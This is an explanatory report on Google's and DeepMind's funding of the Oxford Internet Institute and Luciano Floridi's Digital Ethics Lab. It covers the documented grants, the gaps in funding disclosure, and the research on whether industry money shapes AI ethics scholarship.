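# Google's funding of the Oxford Internet Institute and Luciano Floridi's Digital Ethics Lab

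## What Google paid for at Oxford

The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) is a department of the University of Oxford that studies how the internet and society affect each other. During the 2010s it received research funding from Google and, separately, from DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence (AI) company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Some of that research dealt with rules that Google itself might have to follow, such as what internet companies owe the public, or what people can demand to know when software decides whether they get a loan or parole. The OII's best-known academic in this field was the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had funding from technology companies while he advised British and European public bodies on technology policy. Critics have asked whether the money biased the research. Answering them requires first establishing who paid whom, for what, and how much.

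### The institute, the professor and the lab

Google did not provide the OII's founding money. *The Origins of the Oxford Internet Institute*, by Graham, who led the effort to set it up, traces its foundation in 2001 to a gift from Dame Stephanie Shirley, who had made her fortune in technology and insisted that the government match it. The public share came from the Higher Education Funding Council for England, according to the OII. Graham had also held talks in 1998 and 1999 with Microsoft and with ICL, Fujitsu's British arm, about what to do with the building that later housed the OII. Looking back, he asked whether outside funders of universities are "facilitators or shapers". By 2010 Google was writing about OII lectures on its Europe blog, which is evidence of contact but not of payment.

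Floridi arrived three years later as Professor of Philosophy and Ethics of Information. According to his Oxford Internet Institute staff profile, *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he held the post from May 2013 until July 2023, when he left to found the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. The University of Oxford gave a later start date, 2 September 2013, in *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, its case study for the national assessment of research.

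Oxford Internet Institute (2017) announced the launch of the Digital Ethics Lab on 17 May 2017, midway through Floridi's time there. He directed the lab from its launch until June 2021. It was set up to study the ethics of a wide range of digital issues, from algorithms and AI to cyberconflict and e-health, and to offer "independent research, advice, solutions, and strategic options" to interested parties in all sectors. The OII named no founding funder in the announcement, so it remains unclear who paid to start the lab.

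The OII shortened the lab's name to "DELab", which is also the short name of the University of Warsaw's Digital Economy Lab. Google did fund the Warsaw lab, as the Tech Transparency Project, part of the US watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, reported in *Google's Academic Influence in Europe* in March 2018. A sentence that mentions both Google and "DELab" may therefore refer to the Warsaw funding, which has nothing to do with Floridi.

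### What a funder can ask for

Graham's question about facilitators and shapers has a different answer for each kind of money.

A research grant pays for a stated project. The funder knows the subject in advance and can expect the work to be done, perhaps with a report at the end, but under ordinary academic terms it cannot dictate the findings or block publication. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, an investigation for the New Statesman, Williams (2019) quoted Google as saying that its grants were "for discrete pieces of research, not to shape academics' subsequent scholarship". The Oxford Internet Institute tells companies in *Business partnerships* that it typically keeps the intellectual property and the freedom to publish in a research collaboration, which leaves room for contracts on other terms.

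A donor who makes an unrestricted donation cannot demand any particular output, but still chooses the recipient and, by doing so, very often the subject. DeepMind told Williams that it had supported Oxford through several "unrestricted donations". Yet it had also written on its own website that it was paying for a research project at the OII on explainable algorithms. If that project was among the donations, DeepMind knew what the money was for, even though it could not insist on a result.

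In *Understanding life online*, a fundraising brochure from about 2016, the Oxford Internet Institute invited donors to fund three-year research fellowships as a way to build "research and teaching in an area of interest to the funder".

Sponsors of an event or a course get their name on the programme, sometimes seats or a speaking slot, and a chance to meet the people who attend. The OII's clearest case is the Internet Leadership Academy, an invitation-only short course for "global policy and thought leaders" that Google supports. The course produces no research, so nobody could find Google's influence there by reading papers. A sponsor of such a course gains a connection with people who make policy.

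Consultancy gives the payer the most control, because the client sets the question and, depending on the contract, may own the answer or keep it private. The OII sells consultancy to businesses on subjects including AI governance and data ethics. When an academic consults personally, the fee goes to the individual and need not appear in any departmental list. Floridi's profile lists work with Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Tencent, but not the terms. He described his advisory roles, including a seat on a Google AI council in 2019, as unpaid, and Williams did not report any consultancy fee from Google to Floridi.

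### The payments, by recipient

Using freedom of information law, Williams found that Oxford as a whole had received at least £17m from Google over about five years to 2019. Much of it went to technical research. He gave no breakdown by department, so the £17m can't be treated as funding for ethics, let alone for Floridi.

There is no published figure for what Google gave the OII or the Digital Ethics Lab. The OII refused to tell Williams what its Google grants were worth, and its project pages show funders but not amounts. It is still possible to list the work that the two companies supported.

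| Recipient | Payer | What the money supported | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OII (Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo) | Google | Project on the civic duties of online service providers | Workshop in October 2015 |
| OII (Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt) | Google | Work on auditing automated decisions | After January 2017 |
| OII (Wachter and Mittelstadt) | DeepMind | Project on explainable automated decisions | January 2018 to January 2019 |
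| Oxford University, for a student in the Digital Ethics Lab | Google | Doctorate on the ethics of AI | Three years from October 2018 |
| OII (executive education) | Google | Internet Leadership Academy | Recent; no exact dates |

The earliest of these projects examined what firms such as Google, Facebook and Apple owe to society, at a time when courts and regulators were arguing over surveillance and the "right to be forgotten". The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) said the goal was an ethical framework for the companies, particularly for Reform Government Surveillance, a coalition of technology firms that included Google. Google was therefore paying for advice on its own duties. The results were to appear in an academic book and at a one-day meeting. The OII first set the meeting for 2 October 2015, but its later listing, *Workshop “Understanding the Responsibilities of Online Service Providers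 in Information Societies”*, gives 9 October.

The auditing grant is harder to classify. It concerned automated decision-making, in which software makes all or part of a decision about people. Auditing such decisions means keeping enough records for someone to check how they were made. According to Williams, an OII web page described the Google grant as covering the ethical and legal principles behind the auditing debate and the "latent policies" shaping it. An OII spokesperson then told him that the money had enabled an internal workshop at Google. The funding was called a grant, but a workshop inside the funder's own offices has much in common with consultancy.

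The OII ran two other projects with nearly the same title, which could also easily be credited to Google by mistake. Oxford's internal John Fell Fund paid for *Ethical Auditing for Accountable Automated Decision-Making*, which ran from December 2016 to October 2017 and also included plans for an expert workshop. The British Academy, a national body for the humanities and social sciences, paid for *Ethical auditing for automated decision-making*, which ran from January 2018 to June 2021. Neither project's page lists Google as a funder.

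DeepMind's project is the most clearly documented. In *Explainable and accountable algorithms and automated decision-making in Europe*, the Oxford Internet Institute listed DeepMind Technologies Limited as the funder and set out two questions: what information or evaluation could best explain models that are hard to interpret, and which good practices or legal codes could prevent biased or harmful outcomes in sectors that use such systems widely. Wachter, a legal scholar, led the work, and the money also supported some of Mittelstadt's work. In a submission to the REF, the national research assessment, Oxford listed DeepMind among Wachter's funders, alongside a research council, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and two charitable funders.

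Only the doctoral studentship ties Google's money to the Digital Ethics Lab by name. In *Oxford University - OII - Digital Ethics Lab*, a recruitment notice with a January 2018 deadline, Floridi told applicants that the successful student would join the lab, that he and Taddeo would supervise, and that the support came from funding Google had donated to the University of Oxford. Public accounts tend to merge funding for the university, the lab and individual professors. The studentship involved all three, because Google gave the money to the university and it paid for a student who worked in the lab under Floridi.

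Google also backed one of Floridi's Oxford projects outside the OII. The Oxford Initiative on AI×SDGs, at the university's Saïd Business School, collected examples of AI that served the United Nations' development goals. LittleSis, a database of links between organisations and influential people, has kept a copy of the initiative's web page, which lists Facebook, Google and Microsoft as industry partners and Floridi and Taddeo as members of the research team. The page does not show what the partners contributed, which may have been money, data or staff time.

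Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021) reported in *How Google quietly funds Europe’s leading tech policy institutes* that Floridi had received funding from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, the Chinese company Tencent and the Japanese company Fujitsu. His own list of support over five years, on his OII profile, differs slightly. He included Microsoft, left out DeepMind, and added public and academic funders, among them the European Commission and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Neither list gives amounts or separates money for his research group from money for one project, so the lists do not show that he received a fee.

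Money can also reach a researcher through an intermediary. A possible case is AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. The Oxford Internet Institute recorded Floridi's appointment as chair of the forum's scientific committee. The forum's main product was *AI4People* (2018), a paper by Floridi, Cowls, Beltrametti and colleagues that proposed 20 actions to governments and companies, including a new EU agency to supervise AI products. The university wrote in its case study that the Atomium think tank funded the project, and Floridi named Atomium among his funders. It is unclear from the university's account whether any of Atomium's money came from Google, so AI4People does not currently belong on the list of Google's payments.

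### How large the sums might be

The OII's fundraising brochure lists a senior research fellow at £118,061 a year. The OII was also seeking an endowment for Floridi's chair, at £1.44m for ten years or £3.6m in perpetuity. A graduate student's fees and living costs came to between about £24,000 and £36,000 a year, depending on the course and the student's nationality, so a fully funded three-year studentship would have cost about £73,000 to £108,000. If the DeepMind project paid for one senior fellow for its one year, the fellow and a studentship together would have cost roughly £200,000. This estimate uses list prices, not payment records, and leaves out the two other Google projects. The companies may have given much more, but the known work at the OII probably cost tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds, a small part of £17m.

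The OII's general finances support the same conclusion. A spokesperson told Clarke and colleagues that postgraduate courses had brought in at least a third of its income since 2018, and that most research funding came from research councils, charities and foundations. According to the OII, its income in 2024–25 was 48% tuition fees, 33% research, 14% endowments and 5% other activities. Google is not among the supporters the OII thanks for that last 5%, but the list does not cover research income. The 2024–25 figures also do not show the mix in 2015 or 2018.

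Google's funding is easier to quantify at another Oxford body, the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism and is part of the Department of Politics and International Relations. The institute publishes its funders each year, grouped into bands by amount. In 2024–25 the Google News Initiative gave it more than £1m, the only funder in the top band, and YouTube, which Google owns, gave between £200,000 and £500,000. Together they provided at least three-tenths of the institute's turnover of about £3.9m. This money went to Oxford University but not to the OII, so a headline about "Google's Oxford funding" could refer to either institute.

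The sharpest contrast with Oxford is the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, which works on many of the same subjects as the OII. Clarke and colleagues found that it had accepted almost €14m from Google since 2012, about €1.5m a year. Google supplied a third of its third-party funding. In 2018, the Tech Transparency Project had put the total at €9m or more. HIIG's *Financing* lists Google under "initial funding" and describes private contributions to the institute as non-earmarked, meaning that donors do not tie them to particular projects. Three non-profit foundations have backed the institute's new direction since 2025. The OII was twelve years old when Floridi arrived and already had an endowment and public money. Google and DeepMind are known to have paid for only a handful of projects, a student and a course there.

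## How the funding was disclosed

No single public document lists what Google and DeepMind paid for at the OII. A reader has to assemble the list from the institute's website, researchers' profiles, acknowledgements in papers and declarations to public bodies. These sources give some names but no amounts, and only an acknowledgement links the money to a particular paper.

### Where a reader could look

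In 2019 an OII spokesperson told Williams that "we publish the details of all our corporate supporters on our website". The OII's page about the duties of online service providers covers Google's part in one sentence: "This work has been supported by Google." Its page about DeepMind's project on explainable algorithms is almost as brief. Neither page includes the sum, the terms or a list of resulting papers.

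The spokesperson also pointed to the university's published breakdown of income and spending, but that covers Oxford as a whole, so readers can't use it to identify a single grant to the OII. The OII refused to tell Williams what its individual Google grants were worth, unlike many of the other organisations he contacted.

Floridi's profile on the Oxford Internet Institute website is more informative about him than the project pages are. In its "Integrity Statement", he named Google among 11 sources of research funding over "the past five years" and listed more than 20 unpaid advisory roles, including some with regulators. But the statement has no date, so it is unclear which five years he meant, and he did not match funders to projects or papers. He did not list DeepMind, which Clarke and colleagues counted among his funders, possibly because the only DeepMind project on record at the OII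 was Wachter's.

Other universities disclosed less on their profile pages. Clarke and colleagues found no mention of Google on the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's page for Christopher Kuner, a law professor whose post Google partly funded. Kuner replied that his research centre disclosed the support on its governance page.

Declarations to public bodies matter more, because Floridi was advising governments on technology that his funders sold. Oxford was inconsistent in its submissions to the REF. Its case study of Wachter's research, *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, has an entry for DeepMind but gives no sum, date or paper for it. In the same case study, Oxford reported that Google had built her method of explaining decisions into its software, but did not mention that Google and DeepMind have the same parent company. Oxford's case study of Floridi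 has no general list of funders and does not mention Google.

Floridi joined the expert group on AI that the European Commission set up in 2018. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that members who served in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, but that the Commission refused to release their declarations of interests because they contained personal data. It is therefore unclear whether Floridi or any other member declared company funding, or whether the Commission checked. Floridi told EUobserver that he worked with "full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

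The Oxford Internet Institute (2018) announced on 21 November that Floridi would join the board of the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre first published its register of members' interests, *CDEI Advisory Board* (2020), on 1 May 2020, more than 17 months later. The final version, from November 2022, does not include Floridi. It has columns for public appointments, personal and business interests, and political activity, but none for research grants. One member's tie to DeepMind is visible because his job title at Cambridge was "DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning". An academic with a company grant and an ordinary title might have had nothing to enter.

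### The right-to-explanation paper and the grants that followed

The OII's most disputed case began with a legal paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. Researchers, journalists and public bodies were claiming that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to apply from 2018, would entitle people to an explanation of any decision that software made about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in the paper that it would not. Companies that used such software had an obvious stake in the answer.

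Wachter and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A lender explains its credit-scoring system if it tells every applicant, before any decision, what sorts of data the software considers and what the score is for. It explains a decision if it tells one applicant why she got her particular score, which it can normally do only afterwards. The researchers held that the GDPR's binding articles on access and notification (Articles 13 to 15) secure only the first kind of explanation, which they called a "right to be informed". The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" in Recital 71, but this is part of the preamble and isn't binding. They also noted that an earlier draft had contained a right to have decisions explained, and concluded that legislators had left it out on purpose.

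They wrote that the law risked being "toothless" and proposed legislative steps to strengthen it. Other lawyers thought they had read it too narrowly. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in the same journal, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the right was not "illusory", because Articles 13 to 15 already entitle people to "meaningful information".

Wachter and colleagues posted a preprint of the article, dated 28 December 2016, on 24 January 2017. Williams dated the journal publication to that January, but it must have been later, because the journal version includes a citation to a web page consulted on 20 April 2017. This fits Oxford's account to the REF that Wachter began the paper at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, and revised and published it after joining Oxford on 22 February.

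In the journal, all three authors credited the Turing Institute and PETRAS, a publicly funded research hub on internet-connected devices. Mittelstadt also credited the John Fell Fund. They declared no conflicts of interest. Williams's account does not contradict the funding note, since he reported that the Google grant came after the article and that DeepMind committed its money later in 2017. But he gave no date for the Google grant. If it arrived between January and the journal's publication, the authors could still have mentioned it.

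The declaration of no conflicts is more open to question than the funding note. Google had supported Floridi's 2015 project, and he had served on Google's advisory board on the "right to be forgotten", another dispute about European data law. Neither was a source of funding for the 2017 paper. Whether he should have declared them depends on how broadly the journal defined a conflict and how many past years it asked authors to cover.

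The John Fell money is easy to confuse with Google's. The John Fell grant that Mittelstadt credited was probably the one that funded the Oxford Internet Institute's auditing project, which began in December 2016. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Cath's introduction to a journal issue that she edited with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, describes three workshops that the four organised at the OII and the Turing Institute in 2017 and 2018. One had the same title as the John Fell project, but Google's grant paid for a different workshop, held inside the company.

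Another of the three workshops, "Explainable and Accountable Algorithms", had almost the same title as the DeepMind project. Cath thanked the OII, the Turing Institute and PETRAS for their support, but not DeepMind. The similar titles do not prove that DeepMind paid for the workshop, and the OII has not published how it spent the grant.

### The missing acknowledgements

Williams found two papers on algorithmic accountability, published after DeepMind's project began in January 2018, in which Wachter and Mittelstadt did not acknowledge DeepMind. Floridi did not co-write either paper. When Williams asked the OII for papers that did acknowledge Google or DeepMind, it sent him four, all written or published in April 2019 or later.

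Williams's two-month investigation also began around April, so his questions may have prompted the acknowledgements. But the project ended in January 2019, so its papers could also be expected to appear that spring. A paper published early in 2018 could have been finished before DeepMind's money arrived, since the right-to-explanation paper took about four months or more to get from manuscript to journal. Williams did not name any of the six papers, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

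A university spokesperson told Williams that Oxford's publications "will always acknowledge the source of any funding that has supported the work". Under that rule, Wachter and Mittelstadt could leave DeepMind out of a paper that other money had paid for. Academics outside the dispute told Williams that the normal practice was broader, and that authors should disclose any corporate funding in the area of the paper's topic. By that standard, the two papers fell short if the authors already had the grant, even if other money had paid for the writing. The broader rule suits this case better, because a reader judging a paper on algorithmic accountability would want to know that an AI company was paying its authors' institute for work on the same subject.

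In its defence, the OII also told Williams that business supplied only a small proportion of its income, that outside funding did not compromise its research, and that Wachter and Mittelstadt had recently acknowledged DeepMind in papers that criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Business may well supply only a small share of the department's income, but DeepMind was the only funder that the OII listed for Wachter's project. The conclusions of the recent papers do not explain why two earlier papers lacked an acknowledgement.

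Later lists of funders could also mislead readers, even when they were accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies*, a press release from December 2019, introduced a programme coordinated by Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell. DeepMind was not among the five funders it named, and the OII had no reason to include it, because DeepMind's project had ended 11 months earlier. But the programme covered explainable AI, and someone who read only the release would not learn that DeepMind had recently paid for work on that subject.

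### Floridi's own papers

Floridi's funding notes from these years vary. In the right-to-explanation paper, he credited public and charitable research bodies. Cath's 2018 introduction credits PETRAS for Floridi's editing and states at the end that "all authors" had no conflicts of interest. By then Google had already donated the money for a doctoral student in his lab. The statement may not have covered him, because Cath was the introduction's only named author. She did disclose in footnotes that one editor belonged to AI4People and one sat on a Council of Europe committee, but these are roles rather than funding.

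According to EUobserver, Floridi did declare direct funding from Google and Facebook in a paper on AI principles that he published while serving on the European Commission's expert group. This suggests that he did not routinely hide Google's support. EUobserver also described the Digital Ethics Lab as funded by Google and Microsoft, but did not give amounts or name any grants.

Three publications are too few to show how often Floridi disclosed company money between 2017 and 2022. He has written more than 150 papers. A fair test would be to take a random sample from those years, separate the funding notes from the competing-interest statements, and compare both with the dates of his grants. That comparison is difficult because neither Floridi nor the OII has published the dates for most of the company money.

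### What the OII publishes now

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Transparency* page refers readers to the institute's giving page for information about funding. An older version of that page, updated in January 2026, gave a breakdown of the institute's income for 2024–25 but named supporters only for the 5% from other activities. They include the Alan Turing Institute, a government department, several universities and the publishing and data company RELX. Google is not among them, but it could still have funded research, because the page named no individual research funders.

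The OII described the 33% it attributed to research as overheads from research projects plus "JRAM", Oxford's formula for sharing out income among its departments. On that description, the figure leaves out much of what funders pay, such as the salaries of researchers on a project. The OII gave charities, foundations and research councils as examples of who funds its projects. Higher on the same page, it also listed industry and referred readers to its project pages for details.

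The Oxford Internet Institute (OII) does mention a "Google-supported" short course elsewhere on its site, on the *Policy engagement* page, but gives no date or amount. The course is apparently the Internet Leadership Academy. Such a course would seem to belong under "other activities", so either it ran outside 2024–25 or the OII counted the money under another heading.

The Oxford Internet Institute dropped both the breakdown and the list of supporters from the newer version of its giving page, which now describes what gifts pay for and how to make one. Readers who follow the advice on the transparency page and reach this version won't find the names of any current funders.

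Oxford's structure allows fuller disclosure. The Reuters Institute publishes its funders' contributions as ranges, even though it has no accounts separate from its department's. But it does not match funders to individual papers.

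## Whether the money influenced research

The best-known evidence that Google's money affects scholarship comes from *Google Academics Inc*, a July 2017 report by the Google Transparency Project, part of the Campaign for Accountability (CfA). Very little of the report concerns Oxford. The project studied 329 papers on public policy, published between 2005 and 2017, that Google had "in some way funded", and found that authors had not disclosed the funding in 66% of them.

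### How the 2017 report counted papers

The project's researchers followed anecdotal leads and then ran three searches of Google Scholar. They first searched for papers on subjects such as antitrust, copyright, patents and tax by award winners named on Google's disclosure pages, keeping those published after the year of the author's first award. They then searched for the same subjects combined with phrases such as "grant from Google". Finally, they looked for other papers by authors found through the second search and the leads, in case they had acknowledged Google in only some of their papers.

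The second search could find only papers that disclosed Google's support, while the third targeted papers that might not have disclosed it. The 66% rate therefore applies only to the papers the project collected, and a different mix of searches would have produced a different rate.

The project also split the papers by type of funding. Direct funding went to an author, and indirect funding to an organisation that the author worked for or was affiliated with.

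| | Indirect funding | Direct funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acknowledged | 131 | 85 | 216 |
| Acknowledged | 19 (printed as 29) | 94 | 113 |
| Total | 150 | 179 | 329 |

The printed 29 is almost certainly a typing error, because it would make the indirect column add up to 160 and the row to 123. The headline figures don't depend on it. A more important error is the project's statement that authors failed to disclose even direct funding in "more than a quarter (26%) of cases". That 26% is 85 out of all 329 papers, but only 179 were directly funded, and 85 is 47% of those. The project therefore understated its own most damaging finding by nearly half. Most of the 66% of papers that didn't disclose their funding were indirectly funded (131 of 216), and an author's duty to disclose is least clear for indirect funding.

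The project also claimed that the "overwhelming majority" of the papers tended to support Google's positions. Its analysts checked each paper for the author's identity, the relevance of the subject and any acknowledgement of Google, but the published method has no step for judging which side a paper took and no comparison with unfunded authors. Antitrust was the largest subject, with 113 papers, and the number of studies peaked in 2012, when American and European regulators were investigating Google. The company may have paid for more papers because it was under threat, but law professors also write more about antitrust when a big case is in the news.

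Oxford appears in the text in a list of European universities. None of the search terms was about AI, algorithms or ethics, although broad ones such as "regulation" could have matched an OII paper. Only one known payment to the OII, for the 2015 project on online service providers, clearly falls within the period the report covers. DeepMind's project and the doctoral studentship began after the report came out.

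The student newspaper Cherwell, in *Oxford academics involved in Google's push to influence public policy*, reported that the Oxford authors who had received Google's money had declared it. It did not name the authors or their papers. Cherwell also called Google a key funder of the OII but gave no figure, and the known payments suggest a smaller role. CfA's 2018 follow-up on Europe concentrated on institutes that Google had helped to set up, and the OII was not one of them.

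### The objections, and Oracle's money

Google responded on the day CfA published its report. *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* called the report "highly misleading" because CfA had attributed to Google any work supported by an organisation that Google belonged to or had ever given money to. Google also wrote that it required grantees to disclose its support, and that many of the listed academics had criticised the company. By CfA's count, nearly half of the directly funded papers did not disclose Google's support. But CfA also counted an author's later papers as funded, and Google's rule may have covered only the work it had paid for.

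Bridy and Perzanowski (2017), two law professors on the project's list, objected in *Academics on Google's payroll?* that the list included people who had never received anything from Google. Bridy was an unpaid affiliate of a Stanford centre that Google supported. Perzanowski had written papers with someone whose employers had received Google money. Other scholars were listed because they had received small stipends for summer work as students.

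CfA conceded some of these points in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, published three days after the report. It removed Bridy's two papers and admitted that it had wrongly accused two other authors of not disclosing funding. It had also counted a 2014 fellowship as funding for a 2011 paper. It kept Perzanowski's papers, on the grounds that the database named his co-author as the recipient of the funding. The corrections hardly changed the totals. The web version of the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* has 330 papers, 65% of them without disclosure.

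CfA maintained that indirect funding should count, arguing that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying the institution instead of the academic. That is a fair point in Oxford's case, since Google gave the money for a student in Floridi's lab to the university. The rule is reasonable for deciding what readers should know, but it is a poor measure of influence because it would make every policy paper by an OII employee "Google-funded", including papers by Google's critics there.

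CfA refused to name its own backers. The only one publicly known was the software company Oracle, then in a billion-dollar copyright fight with Google over the Java programming language. Williams wrote that Oracle's funding "later emerged", but Google had pointed it out in its reply on the first day. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compares Big Tech's research funding with Big Tobacco's, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) found the reply ironic because Google, in distrusting work that a rival had paid for, had accepted that funding can bias research. Oracle's money is a good reason to check CfA's figures, which contain errors in both directions. CfA listed some authors wrongly, but it also understated how often directly funded authors failed to disclose their funding.

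### How a grant could shape research

Researchers at institutes with Big Tech funding told Clarke and colleagues that they felt no outward pressure to go easy on their funders. Most critics don't allege such pressure, but describe ways money could change a field without anyone giving an order.

In a field where views differ, a company can influence research by funding scholars who already agree with it, without interfering in their work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this "industrial selection". Funding helps these scholars publish, and publishing helps them win promotion, so the balance of views in the field shifts without anyone changing their mind. An academic who spoke anonymously to Clarke and colleagues described something similar, adding that companies preferred scholars with political connections.

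Emails obtained by the Google Transparency Project show that in 2011 a Google employee offered Daniel Crane, a law professor at Michigan, a grant for a paper on whether search engines should have to treat all services equally. Crane declined the money, wrote a paper sceptical of such a rule, and sent Google the draft. Fortune (2017) quoted him as saying that money "does get in the way of objective academic research". If he had accepted the grant, Google would have appeared to have paid for his view, even though he evidently held it without the money.

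Floridi fits the anonymous academic's description in one respect, because he advised several governments and regulators. At Oxford, the Google grant reportedly followed the paper denying a right to explanation, which would also be consistent with Google selecting academics whose views already suited it. Abdalla and Abdalla cited the case as an example of such selection. They wrote that after the funding the academics published more papers "in line with industry positions" without disclosing the connection. Their source was Williams, who reported the two missing acknowledgements of DeepMind but did not say that the papers favoured industry.

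Google had also supported Floridi's work in 2015, so the relationship did not begin with the paper. A company that wanted only expertise on automated decisions might well have chosen the same people. To determine whether Google was seeking influence, one would need to know whom it considered and turned down. Oxford confirmed to Williams that in five years it had not rejected any offer of funding from Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple or Microsoft.

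Google's money may also have affected which questions researchers asked. Tommaso Valletti, formerly the European Commission's chief competition economist, told Clarke and colleagues that influence also affects "the kind of questions you ask yourself". CfA found a clear example in the United States, where Google gave Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, an "unrestricted" $40,000 for research on copyright. Two Google employees then helped him frame his interview questions. He disclosed both the money and the help. In Belgium, Google funds grants to a network of economists, one of whom told Clarke and colleagues that the company sends them topics under debate, such as the EU's Digital Markets Act. So DeepMind's description of its gifts to Oxford as "unrestricted" is not much reassurance by itself.

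Kayser-Bril, in *How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, suggested that applicants may adjust their own proposals to suit Facebook. Because the company alone decides which proposals to fund, he argued, researchers have to guess which subjects would put it off. Sergio Splendore, a Milan sociologist with a Facebook grant, disagreed. He told Kayser-Bril that the company chose a project and then waited for the results, without the "absurd rules" of other funders. Splendore was describing what happens after a grant is awarded, so both could be right.

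Most of the evidence suggests that company money did not steer the OII's research. The institute was studying how to audit automated decisions before either company paid for work on the subject, and it continued long after DeepMind's project had ended, so neither company created the institute's interest. DeepMind's project did not examine whether automated decision systems should be used at all, but the auditing projects that Oxford and the British Academy paid for also largely left that question aside.

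Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, objects to universities taking such money whatever their researchers find, so such evidence cannot rebut him. Williams quoted him as writing that a university "abdicates its central role" when a firm pays it to study the moral, political and legal implications of the firm's core business. Google's project on the duties of online companies and DeepMind's on explaining algorithms both fit that description closely.

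Victoria Nash, the OII's director, told Clarke and colleagues that many of the institute's staff and students had been "the strongest critics of the practices of tech firms". The anonymous academic's reply to this kind of defence was that companies do not try to erase criticism, but amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with". Nash's point doesn't answer that argument, because a department could be full of critics whose views companies can tolerate. Google's reported use of Wachter's method for explaining decisions in its own software might be an example, or it might just mean that the method is good. But any critical paper can be made to fit the argument. Anyone using it against the OII would need to first say which criticism Google could not live with (perhaps a call to ban a profitable product or break up the company) and then check whether the funded researchers avoided it.

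In May 2019, seven weeks after Google cancelled the AI council he had joined, Floridi published *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, which lists five "risks of being unethical" (Floridi 2019). One is "ethics bluewashing", his name for what is usually called ethics washing, in which an organisation makes itself look more ethical than it is. Another is "ethics lobbying", the use of ethics to delay or weaken legislation. The paper shows that he took companies' misuse of ethics seriously and was willing to say so in print while he had industry funding. But both terms concern what companies do with ethics, not how a company's grant might affect an ethicist.

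Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, thought that funders might also gain from doubt. He told Clarke and colleagues that a company can pay "very pedantic academics" to explore the nuances of a subject, making rules that regulators take for granted look uncertain. Oles Andriychuk, a law lecturer at Strathclyde, had noticed funded academics making technical arguments that were "not wrong" but slowed the process down. The right-to-explanation paper similarly challenged a right that others were already relying on, but it lists public and charitable funders. If Andriychuk is right, a company may benefit from paying for a paper even when the paper is correct. The scholar has still done nothing wrong by pointing out a real gap in a law.

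Lina Dencik, co-director of the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff, told Williams that company funding creates "a level of dependency", especially when academics are under such pressure to raise outside money. Nash answered that the OII drew on diverse sources, as the government wanted universities to do, and a spokesperson denied that it depended on any one of them. The known figures support this for the department as a whole, but DeepMind was the only listed funder of Wachter's project. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may be careful even if the department could easily do without the money.

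The terms of a grant can make this worse. Kayser-Bril cited a German newspaper's finding that Facebook had reserved the right to stop funding an ethics institute in Munich from one year to the next if it disliked the staff. He also wrote that the New America Foundation, a Google-funded American think tank, parted with a team that had criticised Google's market power after Google pressed for this. Google denied doing so. Nobody has reported a comparable episode at Oxford. Google told Clarke and colleagues that it had "rigorous measures to ensure independence", but outsiders can't check what those measures were without the OII's grant agreements.

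### What larger studies have measured

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding they could establish, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from a large technology company. That was only slightly higher than the 52% among all the computer scientists with known funding. For another 16 AI ethics researchers, there was too little public information. If none of them had taken such money, the share would be 39%, and if all had, 71%.

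These figures do not show why technology companies funded research. Abdalla and Abdalla compared them with tobacco companies, which paid for a great deal of sound research, much of it on causes of illness other than smoking, for reasons that internal documents later revealed. They cited leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone", but noted that no litigation had yet uncovered the kind of evidence that exposed the tobacco companies. They argued that money could distort research whether or not technology companies intended it to, and did not claim that the companies did. They did not test this argument by comparing what funded and unfunded ethicists wrote.

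More recent studies are larger, but most count papers without evaluating them. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. They also reported that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. This comparison is less convincing because they seem to have divided each group's h5-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations) by its number of papers, which favours groups with fewer papers.

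*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at authors' employers instead. It found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on natural language processing had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and noted that the field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Neither method would have picked up the two Oxford papers that Williams questioned, because their authors worked for a university and did not mention DeepMind.

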